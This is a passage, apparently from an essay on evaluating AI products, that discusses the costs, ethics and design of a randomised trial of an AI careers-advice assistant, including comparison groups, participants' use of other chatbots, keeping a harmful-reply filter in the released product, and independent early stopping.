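At the pay rates Luettgau and colleagues used, a one-hour first session and an hour of follow-up would cost £30 per person, or £60,000 for 2,000 people, before the cost of staff and counsellors. That is a lot for a small team, but little for a company whose advice might lead thousands of people to resign.

Participants may object to missing out on the assistant. While nobody knows whether it helps, the company isn't knowingly denying anyone a benefit, though this defence weakens as evidence builds up. The company could give the comparison groups access after six months, but promising this at the start would turn them into waiting lists, and people might put off their decision. The company should not enrol people who have to answer a job offer this week, and nobody should have to give up a careers adviser to take part.

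The company also can't realistically stop people from using other chatbots for six months, and shouldn't try. If many people in the comparison groups use them, the trial measures what the new assistant adds to the AI that people already have, which is what a customer needs to know. Forbidding AI would also deter people from taking part, as METR found when programmers refused to work without it. METR has since considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. A shorter experiment could work for the counsellors' marks, which the company collects after a week, but not for satisfaction after six months.

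People who do get the assistant also need protection. Without the filter that Luettgau and colleagues used, about 1% of their participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. A company that uses a filter in its trial should keep it in the released product, because the trial only tested the assistant with the filter. The company should also ask someone independent to check the results before the trial ends and stop it if one group is clearly doing worse, as when encainide and flecainide were withdrawn from the heart trial.
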